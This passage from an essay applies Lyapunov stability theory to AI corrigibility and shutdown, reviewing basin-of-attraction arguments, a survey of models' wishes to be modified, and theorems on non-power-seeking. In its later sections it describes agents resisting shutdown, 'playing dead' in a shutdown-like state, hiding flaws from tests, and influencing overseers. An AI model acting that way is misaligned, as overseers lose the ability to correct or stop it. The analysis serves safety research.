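over all future time. The best choice is u = −x and w = −y, and the cost-to-go is V₁. If the costs in the y direction count ten times as much, the total to minimise is that of x² + u² + 10(y² + w²). The two directions don't affect each other, so the best choice stays the same, but the cost-to-go is now V₂. The two agents behave identically from every state. Yet if they could choose where to start, one would pick (0, 1) and the other (3, 0).

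V doesn't rank separate targets either. The system x' = x − x³ on the interval from −2 to 2 settles at 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its starting state. A complete Lyapunov function must be higher at the unstable equilibrium 0 than at either target, but its value at 1 may be lower or higher than its value at −1. Norton notes that, in general, different complete Lyapunov functions can order the components differently, as long as they respect the direction of motion.

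Observing the choice between two starting points would separate the two agents, but it requires an experiment from outside the system. Flint suggests another test, retargetability: whether a microscopic change gives the system a new target that it reaches just as reliably. For a robot, changing a few memory cells may be enough. For a ball in a valley, no such change exists, and for a tree, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells. A simple model is

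x' = −(x − r), r' = 0,

where r is a stored target. A push on x dies out, but a change in r lasts, and x then converges to the new value. This also describes a thermostat with a dial, so retargetability doesn't single out agents by itself.

The review of Flint's essay proposes learning as an additional requirement: an agent can steer many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Suppose x' = bu, where b is either 1 or −1. The rule u = −x makes x converge to zero if b = 1 and diverge if b = −1. A system that tries a small input, observes which way x moves and chooses the sign of u accordingly succeeds in both cases. The review argues that without the learning requirement, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies.

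### Lyapunov theory in other categories

A more general Lyapunov theory doesn't supply a goal either. In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) use category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. To define stability, they require a space of states, a notion of time whose intervals can be added, an ordered object for comparing measurements, and a distance. Their Lyapunov morphism is a map from states to measurements whose value never rises over time and lies between two increasing functions of the distance from the equilibrium. They prove that an equilibrium is stable exactly when such a map exists.

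This extends the theorem to other kinds of spaces and maps, not to a larger class of differential equations. For example, V must be continuous only if the chosen category requires it. If it doesn't, the system x' = x³ sin²(π/x) has a discontinuous V on the interval from −1 to 1, although it has no continuous V of the usual kind. This discontinuous V is the largest distance from the origin that the state will ever reach.

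The theorem uses the flow, the complete set of trajectories, which the direct method was meant to avoid computing. Ames and colleagues leave the version based on a local rule of motion to a sequel. A related categorical framework also covers switched, hybrid and random systems, and gives conditions for convergence as well as stability.

### Does corrigibility have a basin of attraction?

An AI system is corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes and doesn't resist being switched off. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more so. Even if it knows its overseer's preferences only approximately, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it will build successors that are closer to what the overseer wants. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on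 a balance beam, where any error would be fatal.

Max Harms (2024) made a similar argument in *0. CAST* for systems whose only goal is corrigibility, claiming that nearly corrigible systems would assist in their own correction. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether human values also have a basin of attraction.

Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes would push a system off course. A formal version would need a state x that describes one generation of the AI system and everything that shapes the next, and a function V that is zero for fully corrigible systems and positive otherwise. It would also need an inequality such as

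V(next generation) ≤ ρV(x) + d, with 0 ≤ ρ < 1,

where ρ measures how well each round of correction works and d bounds the new errors it introduces. If correction works wherever V ≤ c, the system provably stays in this region as long as d ≤ (1 − ρ)c. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.9, each generation may add errors of up to 0.1. With ρ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01.

All of these are missing. The state would have to include the developers and their tests as well as the network, and no one has a rule of motion for that combination. No accepted measure of corrigibility exists, so ρ, d and c have no values. Harms has since also acknowledged that a system can be close to corrigible in its behaviour but far from it in design, so that removing the last flaws would mean building an almost entirely new system.

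A basin must also have width in every direction in which errors can occur. In the system x' = −x, y' = y, the x direction is stable, but the state converges to the origin only if y starts at exactly zero. If 1,000 independent directions each had a 99% chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were stable would be about 0.004%. Defenders reply that the directions are not independent, and that training and self-modification change a system in relatively few of them.

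### Flaws that testing doesn't reveal

Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that correction will stop working once developers have removed the flaws they can detect. The paper compares the developers to builders who can test a new type of cargo ship only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find, but they can't know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear without a theory of how those conditions differ from the tests. For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has carried out large research projects, improved itself and examined its own motives. Training the system not to show a bad behaviour may hide the cause instead of removing it.

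Gillen's objection is that correction lowers only the visible part of V. Suppose the visible flaws start at 0.8 and halve every round, while the hidden flaws start at 0.1 and grow by 5% every round. The total falls from 0.9 to about 0.15 over six rounds, then rises, passing 1 by round 48. Tests that measure only visible flaws show steady improvement throughout.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* defends the idea and sets out three conditions:

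- The AI system must be willing to change its goals, and to keep changing them while they are still wrong.
- The changes must aim at what people want, so the system has to care about this from the start.
- Repeated changes must bring net progress towards full alignment, without leaving the basin on the way.

The requirement of net progress is a descent condition over several steps. The essay explains why a capable and well-intentioned system might satisfy it, but doesn't prove that one would. In the discussion of Gillen's essay, a defender adds that the AI system can take over more of the correction as it becomes more capable, so human ability need not set the limit. Another commenter asks why a system couldn't notice a problem while still willing to report it. Gillen accepts that this can happen but expects many such changes of mind to be too fast or too messy to catch.

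*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* (2025) tried to test the idea by asking 22 language models from five companies how much they would want to be modified. The questions covered 173 traits, such as "honest" and "deceptive", each of which the author scored for alignment. The correlation between a model's answers and these scores was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 0.04 for Grok 4.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The author concluded that alignment is a target of training rather than a natural attractor.

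These results count against an attractor that draws in every model, but they don't rule out a basin that contains only some models. The models' answers are also weak evidence of how they behave. GPT-4o, for example, opposed becoming more sycophantic, although it was widely criticised for sycophancy. The basin argument is about how a system changes when it helps design its successor, and a survey of existing models doesn't show that.

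### When does willingness to shut down survive small changes?

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) gives exact answers to the narrower question of whether an agent that doesn't avoid shutdown in one environment will still not avoid it in a similar one. The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent collects rewards as it moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on its actions. Shutdown is a set of states that the agent can't leave.

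One theorem concerns agents that nearly maximise a known reward. Suppose every policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy that is within ε/2 of the best and doesn't "play dead" shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. The measure of similarity compares the rewards and transitions of the two environments, so they need not have the same states.

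The simple case of a fixed policy shows how this relates to descent. Let T(x) be the expected number of steps from x until shutdown. T falls by exactly 1 per step on average, so it satisfies the Foster–Lyapunov drift condition. If a change in the environment raises the expected next value of T by at most η < 1 at every state, T still falls by at least 1 − η per step on average. If the original expected time was at most N, the new one is at most N/(1 − η), which is below N + 1 when η < 1/(N + 1). For N = 100, η may be up to about 0.0099. Gunter and colleagues prove a more general result that allows the best policy to change with the environment.

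An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but allows it to leave. Suppose we add such a state to an environment. Like shutdown, the state gives no reward, but at each step the agent has a tiny probability of returning to rewarded work. An agent that maximises reward will prefer this state to real shutdown. Reducing the probability makes the new environment as close to the original as we like, but the agent still never shuts down.

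Another theorem covers fixed policies, such as language models, that need not maximise any reward. Here the states are numerical representations of the model's input. Slightly different inputs can lower the probability of shutdown by only a limited amount, which depends on how quickly the policy reaches shutdown in the original environment.

Both theorems show that an agent already known to be safe stays safe after a small change. Unlike the basin argument, they don't claim that an unsafe agent becomes safer. Their definition of safety also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, or to influence the people who decide whether to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down.
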